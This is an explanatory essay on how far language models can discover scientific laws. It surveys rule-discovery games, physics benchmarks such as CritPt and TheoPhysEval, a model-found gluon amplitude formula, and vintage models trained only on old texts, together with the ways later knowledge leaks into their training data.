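These worlds are much harder, at least for small models. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested three recent ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 6.1% of its attempts, and the other two passed none. The researchers then added a scaffold, software that records each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. Gemini's pass rate rose to 15.2%, though this is a small sample (the percentages match two and five passes in 33 attempts). Here too, better predictions did not bring better explanations. Gemini's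 prediction error fell to a tenth of its previous level, but its explanations scored slightly lower, 0.506 instead of 0.539.

Yu and colleagues also sorted the errors that another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made in 243 NewtonBench runs:

| Error | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming something its own data did not support | 25.1% | 19.8% |
| Exploring too few kinds of hypothesis | 16.9% | 14.8% |
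| Keeping a hypothesis despite recognising evidence against it | 15.7% | 9.5% |

The record helped most with abandoning bad hypotheses and least with finding new kinds of hypothesis. Choosing between hypotheses is a separate difficulty. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which uses 118 problems from current research, found that models did not consistently pick the best law from the candidates they had generated.

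Telling a model that a law has changed also gives it a hint, so *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a room with ordinary physics alongside 14 rooms that each have one altered law. If a model reports a strange law in the ordinary room, it has made that law up.

### Games with no instructions

Eleusis and NewtonBench specify what the model has to find. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, and sees what changes. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later ones require the player to combine what it has learned.

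The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so the games would depend only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and bouncing. To check that two games were different enough, they looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

They had good reason to worry about recall. While solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC test, Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. Those are the correct codes, but the prompt had not mentioned them or named the test, so the model's training data must have included similar puzzles.

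The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the model takes. According to *VISTA* (2026), matching the human baseline earns full credit, taking more actions earns less, and taking fewer earns up to 115%. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level.

In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%, while people, as a group, could solve every game. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Part of the early gap may have come from the visual format. When *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games as closely as possible in short strings of text, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models.

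By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Tufa Labs scored 72.56% without the adapted setup, using a system that can run offline, and won ARC Prize's competition on these games.

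### What the model remembers between moves

The setup, or harness, is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes that a model chooses to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the game's record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

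The foundation replied that testing every model with the same setup allows fair comparisons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It has since started publishing both kinds of score.

The adapted setup lets the model keep track of its own work, as human players do without trying, but gives it no information about the games. The adapted score therefore better measures whether a model can discover rules, while the standard score also depends on how well the model takes notes. The standard score is still the right one for comparing models from different companies.

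Keeping the private reasoning cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 35.2% on the standard one. A better record of the game probably matters too.

On the adapted setup, Astra at its highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This rules out that it solved the games by blind trial and error. But the score counts only moves in the game, and a model can reason between them without limit, so the result shows only that Astra needs less experience than people do. The full set of runs cost about $17,000.

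Astra's notes are further evidence that it works out how the games operate. In one game it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each pair is the colour of a moving part. In the standard setup, such notes are most of the information the model has, so they must be accurate enough to play from. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of LLMs, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model builds symbolic world models, but says the key question is how robust this ability is.

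### Who wrote the list of possible rules?

Nobody tells the model the rule in these games, so a model that solves one has done more than apply a rule. It has formed a hypothesis from observations and tested it, which is evidence against the claim that language models cannot perform abduction at all.

The designers of these tests have nevertheless made the rules easier to find, because the model can assemble each rule from concepts it already has. Ten yes-or-no experiments are enough to pick one rule out of 1,024, if each experiment eliminates half of those that remain. Including the right rule among the candidates is often harder, as Numberwang found. In Eleusis, every rule is a short statement about rank, suit, colour and order. NewtonBench supplies the variables, and the ARC games are built from ideas that the designers expected any player to have. All three also reliably tell the model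 whether a prediction was right.

Some real discoveries are made by choosing from known possibilities. When Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, he was picking a curve that Greek geometers had described long before. Newton's idea of gravity was new, so he could not have chosen it from existing ideas.

A closer test of Newton's kind of discovery would leave the model to invent the important quantity itself. DiscoverPhysics partly does this by not giving the model a ready-made set of variables. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 6.1% of attempts on it, compared with 37.7% on NewtonBench, although the two benchmarks define success differently. Gemini 3.7 Flash is also a small model, so its failures are weak evidence of how Astra would do in the same worlds.

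## What have models added to working science?

A model's work in real research is hard to assess because nobody knows the answer in advance. But physicists have unpublished results that a model is unlikely to have read, and they can check its answers against these.

### Unpublished problems

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, collected 71 such problems from more than 50 physicists. Each is about as hard as a warm-up project for a new graduate student, and the physicists spent an average of more than 40 hours preparing each one. The answers are long decimals or complicated formulas, so that a model can't get them right by guessing common values such as 0, ½ or π.

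The only problem whose solution is public concerns quantum computers, which store information in easily disturbed units called qubits. One remedy is to spread the information in two qubits over four, which lets the operator detect many errors and discard the affected runs. The solver has to work out how often an error still goes undetected.

A simpler version uses two gates, which are operations that each link one pair of the four qubits. Each gate fails with probability p, and each failure is equally likely to be any of 15 kinds. Three of the 15 do no harm here, and the other twelve divide evenly among three wrong states, so each wrong state has probability 4p/15. The check catches every faulty run except those in which both pairs go wrong in the same way, which happens with probability

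3 × (4p/15)² = 16p²/75

If p is 1%, about 1.6% of all runs go wrong, but only about one in 46,000 of the runs that pass the check.

The full problem has five gates in sequence and a fifth qubit for checking. An error in an early gate can spread through the later ones. Each gate can either work or fail in 15 ways, so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations. The correct answer is a ratio of two polynomials with terms up to p⁵. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed all five attempts without tools, but succeeded in four of five when it could run code. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* notes that in CritPt problems a single wrong sign or missed condition ruins the derivation. If a derivation has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it reaches the right answer only 36% of the time.

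This problem can be solved without a new concept. Zhu and colleagues say that most of their problems involve modifying a published result, applying a known method to a particular system, or filling in steps that a paper left out. Solving them mostly means applying existing knowledge, with some synthesis when a problem needs methods from different areas.

### Why the same model can score 32% or 87%

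GPT-5 solved 5.7% of the CritPt test problems without tools and 12.6% with code and web search. In November 2025, The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led an independent ranking with 9.1%. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with the best score on the original problems, 35.7%. This suggests that the best model still fails about two-thirds of the time at work suitable for a beginning researcher.

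Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, argue that such scores are misleading. Their team at Yale had physicists review six physics benchmarks and look for errors in the questions, the official answers and the marking. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol on CritPt:

| Problems | Tools | Answers used for marking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, original wording | No | Official | 32.3% |
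| 56, original wording | Yes | Derived by the reviewers | 82.6% |
| 54, repaired where necessary | Yes | Derived by the reviewers | 87.5% |

One of the repaired problems was to find the energy of a magnetic material, but it did not specify which of two common conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a solver could do the physics correctly and still get the wrong number.

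Repairs like this one raised the score by only about five points. Most of the increase from 32.3% to 87.5% came earlier, when the team gave the model tools and marked it against different answers, so the higher score is not simply a corrected version of the lower one. The team's figures do not separate the effects of these two changes. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers had to derive their own and could not compare them with the originals.

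A second set of problems supports the view that the low scores understate what models can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3. Chandra and colleagues judge their problems to be more advanced on average than CritPt's, yet Astra scores no higher than 32% on the original CritPt, according to *Is Physics Dead?* by Sous (2026), who is also one of the Yale team. The same model is unlikely to be nearly perfect at the harder problems and poor at the easier ones, so the test conditions probably explain much of the difference.

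A revised version of CritPt has since been released, and it lets models run code. On its harder problems, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

### Adapting a known calculation

Most contributors to TheoPhysEval took a problem they had solved in a recent paper and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one published calculation about black holes assumes five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem is to calculate the same quantity in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they break down. One of the original authors took about a day to do this.

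Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, even though the problem required modifying them. Astra adapted the equations correctly.

Astra also solved 46 of the 50 problems without internet access, although many require formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Astra's success therefore depends on both recall and application.

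According to Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Astra at first seemed to have solved only about 90% of the problems. When the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The physicists who had written those solutions found that it was right. Astra could not have copied its answers to those problems from the physicists, because their answers were different.

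The score may still be a little too high. The experts corrected their solutions after Astra's answers differed from theirs, so an error that appeared in both could have gone unnoticed. Some contributors had also used AI to solve their own problems, so answers may have leaked. Each model attempted the set only once.

No model solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. This failure is only weak evidence of a deeper limitation, even though working back from data to a law is closer to abduction than the other problems are. The solution depends partly on a play on the words of the question, and Astra had worked out unfamiliar rules in the ARC games.

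Physicists already use this ability in their research. Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, told Kagan-Kans that AI helps with calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it comments on almost every one. Another physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 took 10 hours to recreate the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. This shows how much work a model can save, but it is poor evidence of synthesis if the thesis or papers based on it were in the training data.

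### From a calculation to a research project

Models do much worse when they have to carry out a whole project. *PRBench* (2026) asked agents, which are models with software that lets them use tools, to reproduce the computational results of 30 published physics papers. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 34% overall in spring 2026, and no agent reproduced any paper from start to finish. The agents were moderately good at following instructions and understanding the methods, but they consistently failed to reproduce the papers' numbers.

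The task requires no new idea, and the paper describes the method. An agent can understand a simulation in outline and still implement it wrongly, so these failures are better evidence about execution than about originality. Companies have also since replaced the models tested.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026) is a more recent and more demanding test. Its 56 tasks come from the research of 42 physicists, and an agent has to review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. The best of 26 combinations of model and settings passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or about 27%. Researchers who read the best agents' attempts found that the main problems were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, rather than missing knowledge or errors in execution. A pass requires a publishable paper as well as a correct result, so this score is not directly comparable with the 98%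 on TheoPhysEval.

Ansari and colleagues also tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents did not fully solve any of them, and made considerably less progress than similar agents had made in mathematics, where they had solved open conjectures. The team does not describe the physics problems or say how many there were, so it is hard to say how much this result shows.

In Chandra and colleagues' explanation, physicists first construct a theory, then decide which questions to ask of it, and then turn a question into a calculation. Models excel at this late stage, because only then is there a problem with a checkable answer. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher switches to a simpler one that is still interesting. In the team's experience, current agents are not good at this, and when asked for new problems they focus on details that people find dull. The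 team say that they cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

Sous gives two examples of what physicists do before they calculate. In 1983, Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, an unexpected pattern in how electrons in a thin layer conduct electricity in a strong magnetic field. No computer could calculate how such a vast number of electrons affect one another, so Laughlin guessed a formula for their joint state that had the right symmetries, and the guess was correct. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher studied how materials change from one phase to another by solving the problem in 4 − ε dimensions, where it is easier, and then setting ε to 1 to get back to three. In both cases, the physicists had to see which simplification would keep the important part of the problem.

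### A formula for gluons

In early 2026, a model supplied physicists with a new formula about gluons, the particles that carry the force inside atomic nuclei. Physicists describe a particle collision with an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of a particular outcome. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes how it spins relative to its direction of motion. Physicists had generally assumed that if one gluon is minus and all the others are plus, the amplitude is zero at tree level, the simplest approximation.

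*The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explains the usual argument. The calculation multiplies an expression for the plus gluons by the square of the last gluon's momentum. That square is always zero for a massless particle, so the result is zero, provided that the other expression stays finite. But it doesn't stay finite in a special arrangement called the half-collinear regime, where some of its denominators vanish too, and the argument no longer works. (The arrangement requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so no experiment could produce it directly.)

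*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) gives the amplitude for this case. According to OpenAI's announcement in February 2026, the physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand and got very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An unreleased OpenAI model then reached the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists checked the result by standard methods.

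A follow-up paper on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, shows how much such a simplification can help. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), the amplitude for five particles has 44 terms when written out in full. For a certain range of momenta, it reduces to

([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43]

where each bracket is a number calculated from the momenta of two particles. In this form it is easy to guess how the formula might continue for six particles, whereas the pattern is almost impossible to see in 44 terms.

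GPT-5.2 Pro inferred the general formula for the gluons from particular cases. The formula was not in any text, so the model did more than apply known results, and it made a small but real addition to knowledge. However, the physicists chose the problem and calculated the examples in which the model looked for a pattern. The formula also uses only quantities that physicists already had, so it is a new relationship between known concepts rather than a new abstraction.

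Chandra and colleagues cite a "nine loops" calculation by Claude, which Anthropic published in September, as an example of an agent solving a mathematically well-defined problem by itself. Each loop takes a calculation further beyond tree level, and the work grows rapidly with each one. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* ("AI has just 'conquered' mathematics. Are physicists next?"; Huxiu, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem and that Claude solved an open problem about black holes. The Yang–Mills problem concerns the mathematical basis of theories like that of gluons, and critics said that OpenAI had overstated the importance of its result. The article also reports that submissions to the main online archive for high-energy theory rose by about 30% in a year, after never rising by more than 8% in the previous 20 years, but it finds no major physics discovery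 led by AI.

In each of these cases, someone could say precisely what would count as a solution. The article contrasts them with quantum gravity, the attempt to unite quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Its goals are less clear, and the experiments that could decide between theories are far beyond current technology. A model could produce many consistent theories, but nobody could yet tell which was true.

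### History in reverse

Shalyt, Regev, Soljačić and Kaminer argued in July 2026 that AI's contributions to physics have moved away from theories based on principles, the reverse of how physics developed historically.

The results above fit the second half of this description. Models are now excellent at calculation and have begun to find formulas, but they have not yet produced a principle from which other results follow, the way Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's law of gravity. The orbit networks behaved similarly on a small scale, fitting ellipses unless researchers shortened the window.

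But the last ability to appear isn't necessarily out of reach. Developers can reward a model for correct calculations because a program can check them, but a new principle takes much longer to score because its value depends on what other people later explain with it. Models may therefore be weakest at forming principles because this skill is the hardest to train. That would still be a serious obstacle, but it's different from being unable to form principles at all.

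### Ideas for research

Some researchers have separately tested how well models choose problems, by asking them for research ideas. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, which involved more than 100 language-processing researchers, reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, though slightly less feasible. The reviewers did not know which ideas came from the model. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the model generated on a topic were distinct.

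Reviewers can judge an idea's novelty only against what they have read. In 2025, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts concluded that 24% of the proposals paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one. A reviewer who wasn't looking for sources could easily miss this plagiarism and mistake recall for synthesis. Early ratings can also miss flaws in ideas that are new. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that ratings of a model's ideas fell further than those of human ideas once researchers had carried out the projects.

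A much larger study, posted in June 2026, had 6,749 scientists rate ideas derived from their own papers. Scientists know the subjects of their own papers unusually well, so they are more likely than most reviewers to recognise an old idea in new words. Models without written reasoning produced a narrow range of ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider one. The early finding that models repeat themselves may therefore apply less to current models.

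The same study found that the models did not propose null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Scientists need these too. For example, "Fish oil makes no difference to Raynaud's patients" is a good hypothesis, and the 1989 trial supported it for some patients. The models may omit null hypotheses because journals publish fewer negative results, which leaves fewer examples in the models' training data, and because predicting an effect makes a proposal more attractive.

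The scientists preferred familiar ideas, so a low rating could mean either that an idea is bad or that it is far from what the expert already thinks. The ratings are therefore a better guide to whether scientists would take up an idea than to whether it is a valuable synthesis. If experts mark down unfamiliar proposals, a developer who trains a model to please them will also make it more conventional.

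*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by looking for ideas that researchers are unlikely to think of. Its system breaks papers into small conceptual parts and gives each combination of parts two scores. One estimates whether the parts make a coherent research direction, and the other estimates how likely existing researchers are to propose it, given their past work. The system then searches for combinations that score as coherent but unlikely to be proposed.

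This is close to what Swanson did by hand, but an automated search can examine far more combinations. It still combines parts of existing papers, so it can suggest a synthesis more easily than a concept that none of them contain. A coherent combination may also be false, and only an experiment or a proof can show whether it is true.

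## Could a model trained only on old texts rediscover relativity?

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed testing for general AI by training a language model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The model couldn't recall the theory, because its training data would predate it. It can take decades to find out whether a new scientific idea is any good, but physicists already know how general relativity turned out.

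A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) credits the term to the researcher Owain Evans. Several vintage models now exist, and one has attempted to rediscover relativity. In a *Nature* feature, which the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* summarised in September 2026, Philip Ball found that they are still some way from a breakthrough like Einstein's. They are also far weaker than today's leading LLMs, so it is less clear what their failures show.

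### What physicists were missing in 1911

Physicists in 1911 had special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. It describes space and time for observers moving at steady speeds, but leaves out gravity. Physicists also knew that Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and that the pull of the other planets could not explain 43 arcseconds of this turning per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

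Einstein started from the principle that a person in a closed lift cannot tell whether the lift is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space at 9.8 metres per second squared. He didn't build his theory from the Mercury data, as *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points out. There was very little data to generalise from at the time, and the fact that he started from a principle instead is central to the argument of *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026).

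Suppose a beam of light crosses a lift three metres wide that is accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s². The crossing takes a hundred-millionth of a second, during which the acceleration moves the lift upwards relative to the beam by ½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres. To the passenger, the beam seems to bend downwards by that distance, which is less than the width of a proton. If accelerating in a lift really is equivalent to standing still under gravity, gravity must bend light too.

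Einstein had published this argument by 1911, so a cutoff at the end of that year could leave the most important clue in the training data. He had also calculated how far the Sun would bend starlight that grazes its edge:

deflection = 2GM / (c²R) ≈ 0.87 arcseconds

M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. (Einstein got 0.83 because he used less accurate values.) In the finished theory, mass also curves space, which doubles the deflection to 4GM/(c²R), or 1.75 arcseconds. The theory also gives Mercury's 43 arcseconds without any adjustment.

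The two numbers would make a good test, because a model could reach 0.87 by reproducing what was known in 1911 but would have to go beyond that to derive 1.75.

### The Einstein Test

A fuller protocol, called the Einstein Test, is meant to keep developers from tailoring a system to the answer. The developers first hand over the system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles everything people knew before it. The system trains on this material and may consult it again during the test. The testers also describe the problems scientists faced at the time, without pointing to facts whose importance became clear only later.

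The system can then ask for experiments. Human assistants give it any result that was available at the time, and carry out other experiments if people of the period could have done them. They refuse all other requests, and the system has to think of another approach. The test ends when the system gives up or insists on an answer. To pass, it must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. A system that passes could take a second test, in which it would get all of today's knowledge and look for a breakthrough that nobody has made.

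This is a much better test than a single prompt, because the system has to decide what to measure. But all-or-nothing marking would not record partial progress. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published an early version of general relativity that accounts for only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds. It already described gravity through the geometry of space and time, so a system that got that far would deserve most of the credit, but under all-or-nothing marking it would fail. The protocol also doesn't specify how many breakthroughs a system should have to rediscover, or how much time it should get.

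### A model from 1900 and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the most direct attempt so far, in a project called Machina Mirabilis. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters. According to the model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained it first on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on physics texts. He then fine-tuned it on physics examples and applied reinforcement learning, using experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers up to 1905, just before special relativity.

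One of these experiments was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is a continuous wave, a bright enough beam of any colour should work. In fact, red light never knocks electrons out of potassium, however bright it is, while faint violet light does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size hf, where f is the light's frequency and h is a constant. An electron that absorbs one packet leaves the metal with at most

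E = hf − W

where W is the energy it needs to escape. For potassium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts, a unit of energy. A packet of red light carries about 1.8, which is too little. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, so the electron can leave with up to 0.8. Brighter light contains more packets, which release more electrons but give no extra energy to each one.

To explain this effect, Hla's model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, according to *Science and Technology Daily*. This is close to Einstein's idea, but it lacks the link between energy and frequency, so it doesn't explain why red light fails to produce the effect. The model may also have got the idea from its training data, since Isaac Newton had argued in 1704 that light consists of small bodies, and nineteenth-century textbooks still discussed his theory. Most of the time, the model wrote plausible-sounding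 physics that imitated its sources but showed no grasp of how the observations fitted together.

The prompts also gave the model a great deal of help. An experimenter who asks why existing physics can't explain a result reveals that the physics is inadequate, which physicists of the time had to work out for themselves. For general relativity, Hla gave the model the lift thought experiment, which is where Einstein's own reasoning started.

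The rewards used in training may also have helped. If they favoured explanations that later physics confirmed, they pushed the model towards the modern answer even though its corpus contained no modern physics text. The card lists a physics score of 0.58 for this version and identifies a later one, v11, as the best. Without the marking scheme, it is hard to tell how close a score of 0.58 is to a correct theory.

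The near miss is also weak evidence because an experimenter who knows the right answer can pick it out of many bad ones. If one answer in 200 happens to resemble a famous theory, the chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. To tell insight from luck, a researcher would have to report how often each kind of answer appeared.

Plausible old-fashioned prose is no guide either. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". When they asked two humanities scholars to distinguish its writing from genuine Victorian passages, each scholar mistook about 40% of the genuine passages for machine output.

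### How the future leaks in

The best-known vintage model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. In April 2026 they were training a GPT-3-level model, which they hoped to release that summer. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still listed talkie among the largest vintage models.

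Levine and colleagues want to ask such models for inventions from after their cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936. In simpler first tests, they measured how probable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were according to talkie. The model assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events from after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. These results don't show whether it could have come up with any later developments itself.

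They also tested whether vintage models could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after being given a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small share, and every correct program was either a single line or a slight change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the function that decodes it. This only required changing a plus to a minus, but it meant applying an old idea, that subtraction undoes addition, in a notation absent from its training data.

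Some information from after Talkie's cutoff date leaked into its training data. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. The larger version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to remove documents containing anachronisms, but it missed some. Old books can contain later prefaces and footnotes, and wrong dates in library records can let whole modern documents through.

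In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) reported that information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 had leaked into their model, TypewriterLM. They traced both leaks to the library's catalogue, which sometimes dated volumes of journals and other series by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

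Dating every volume of a journal to the year the journal began is an especially serious error in a test about physics, because physicists publish in long-running journals. The *Philosophical Magazine*, for example, began in 1798 and printed Niels Bohr's theory of the atom in 1913. If a catalogue dated the whole series to 1798, a "pre-1900" corpus built from it would include Bohr's paper.

Measured leakage is low. Luo and colleagues tested talkie on 1,025 events from after its cutoff, and even under lenient marking it showed knowledge of only 0.9% of them. But a single passage about curved space could spoil a test of general relativity. The measurement also misses knowledge that a model has but doesn't produce when prompted, and talkie gave full answers about only 34.5% of the events from before its cutoff. A larger model would probably retain more of the rare passages that leak in, so the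 problem may get worse as vintage models improve.

Modern knowledge can also enter after pre-training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during this training, and afterwards the smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists. To keep modern knowledge out, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned TypewriterLM on answers that used only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the".

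### Hiding a discovery from a model that has read about it

A modern model would be a far more capable candidate if it could ignore what it learned from later texts. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of questions about the past, Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 98.2 for historical knowledge and talkie scores 22.6. But Yakura and colleagues warn that telling a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events.

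Researchers can instead disguise the discovery by removing the names and technical terms that would reveal it, though this works only for some discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two rival explanations was the reinterpretation. The five cases included relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model was right 87% of the time with the usual names and 48% of the time with new ones, which is about the same as guessing.

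It still identified relativity every time. The reason is the factor by which moving clocks slow down:

1 / √(1 − v²)

Here v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light, so at v = 0.6 the factor is 1.25. The expression is so distinctive that changing the letters doesn't hide it, which makes relativity a particularly bad choice for a disguised test.

For *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues initially planned to test modern models on landmark discoveries rewritten as conceptual puzzles without the technical vocabulary. The full study used 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One model turned each paper's summary into a description of the problem that left out the solution. Another model, without internet access, then proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism.

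The models produced a workable solution to more than 70% of the problems, but matched the published one less than 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence of real problem-solving rather than recall, but this doesn't follow, because a solution that differs from one paper can still come from another. The models did well when familiar methods were enough and failed when the solution required an analogy from a different field, as you would expect if they were mainly applying methods they knew.

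The ratings for the main study also came from GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models that had proposed solutions. A blind comparison with 20 human experts gives some independent support. In 73.5% of cases, excluding ties, the experts judged that the model's proposal solved the problem better than the published one. But nobody had to carry out the proposals, and in earlier work, ratings of AI ideas fell after researchers tried them.

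Experimenters can search a vintage model's corpus for traces of the discovery and remove them. A modern model's training data certainly includes any landmark discovery, so experimenters can only hope that the model doesn't recognise the question. Mishra and colleagues largely avoid this contamination by using papers that the conference accepted after the models' cutoffs, though early drafts may have circulated sooner. However, few of these papers contain anything comparable to relativity.

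### Too little text and too much hindsight

The most serious problem with vintage models is that there isn't enough old text. GPT-1900 had less than 0.4% as much as Olmo 3. Luo and colleagues compared several models on school science questions, most with four possible answers:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
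| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better on the harder questions than guessing, which would give about 25%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the questions are in modern English and some may require later knowledge. Even so, a model that struggles with school science was unlikely to invent quantum mechanics. GPT-1900 can also process only 2,048 tokens at a time, far fewer than GPT-5 wrote to choose one move in an unfamiliar chess position.

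The text that does exist is of poor quality because software has to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that the resulting errors cut training efficiency to 30% of what a careful human transcription would give. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Better software would help, but AI transcription tools sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

Language is a further limit, because Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly or entirely on English and Einstein published his 1905, 1907 and 1911 papers in German. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's corpus.

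Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic. A twin could help researchers interpret a vintage model's failure to rediscover relativity. If the twin couldn't follow Einstein's derivation even with his paper in its prompt, the vintage model's failure would show only that models of that size are too weak.

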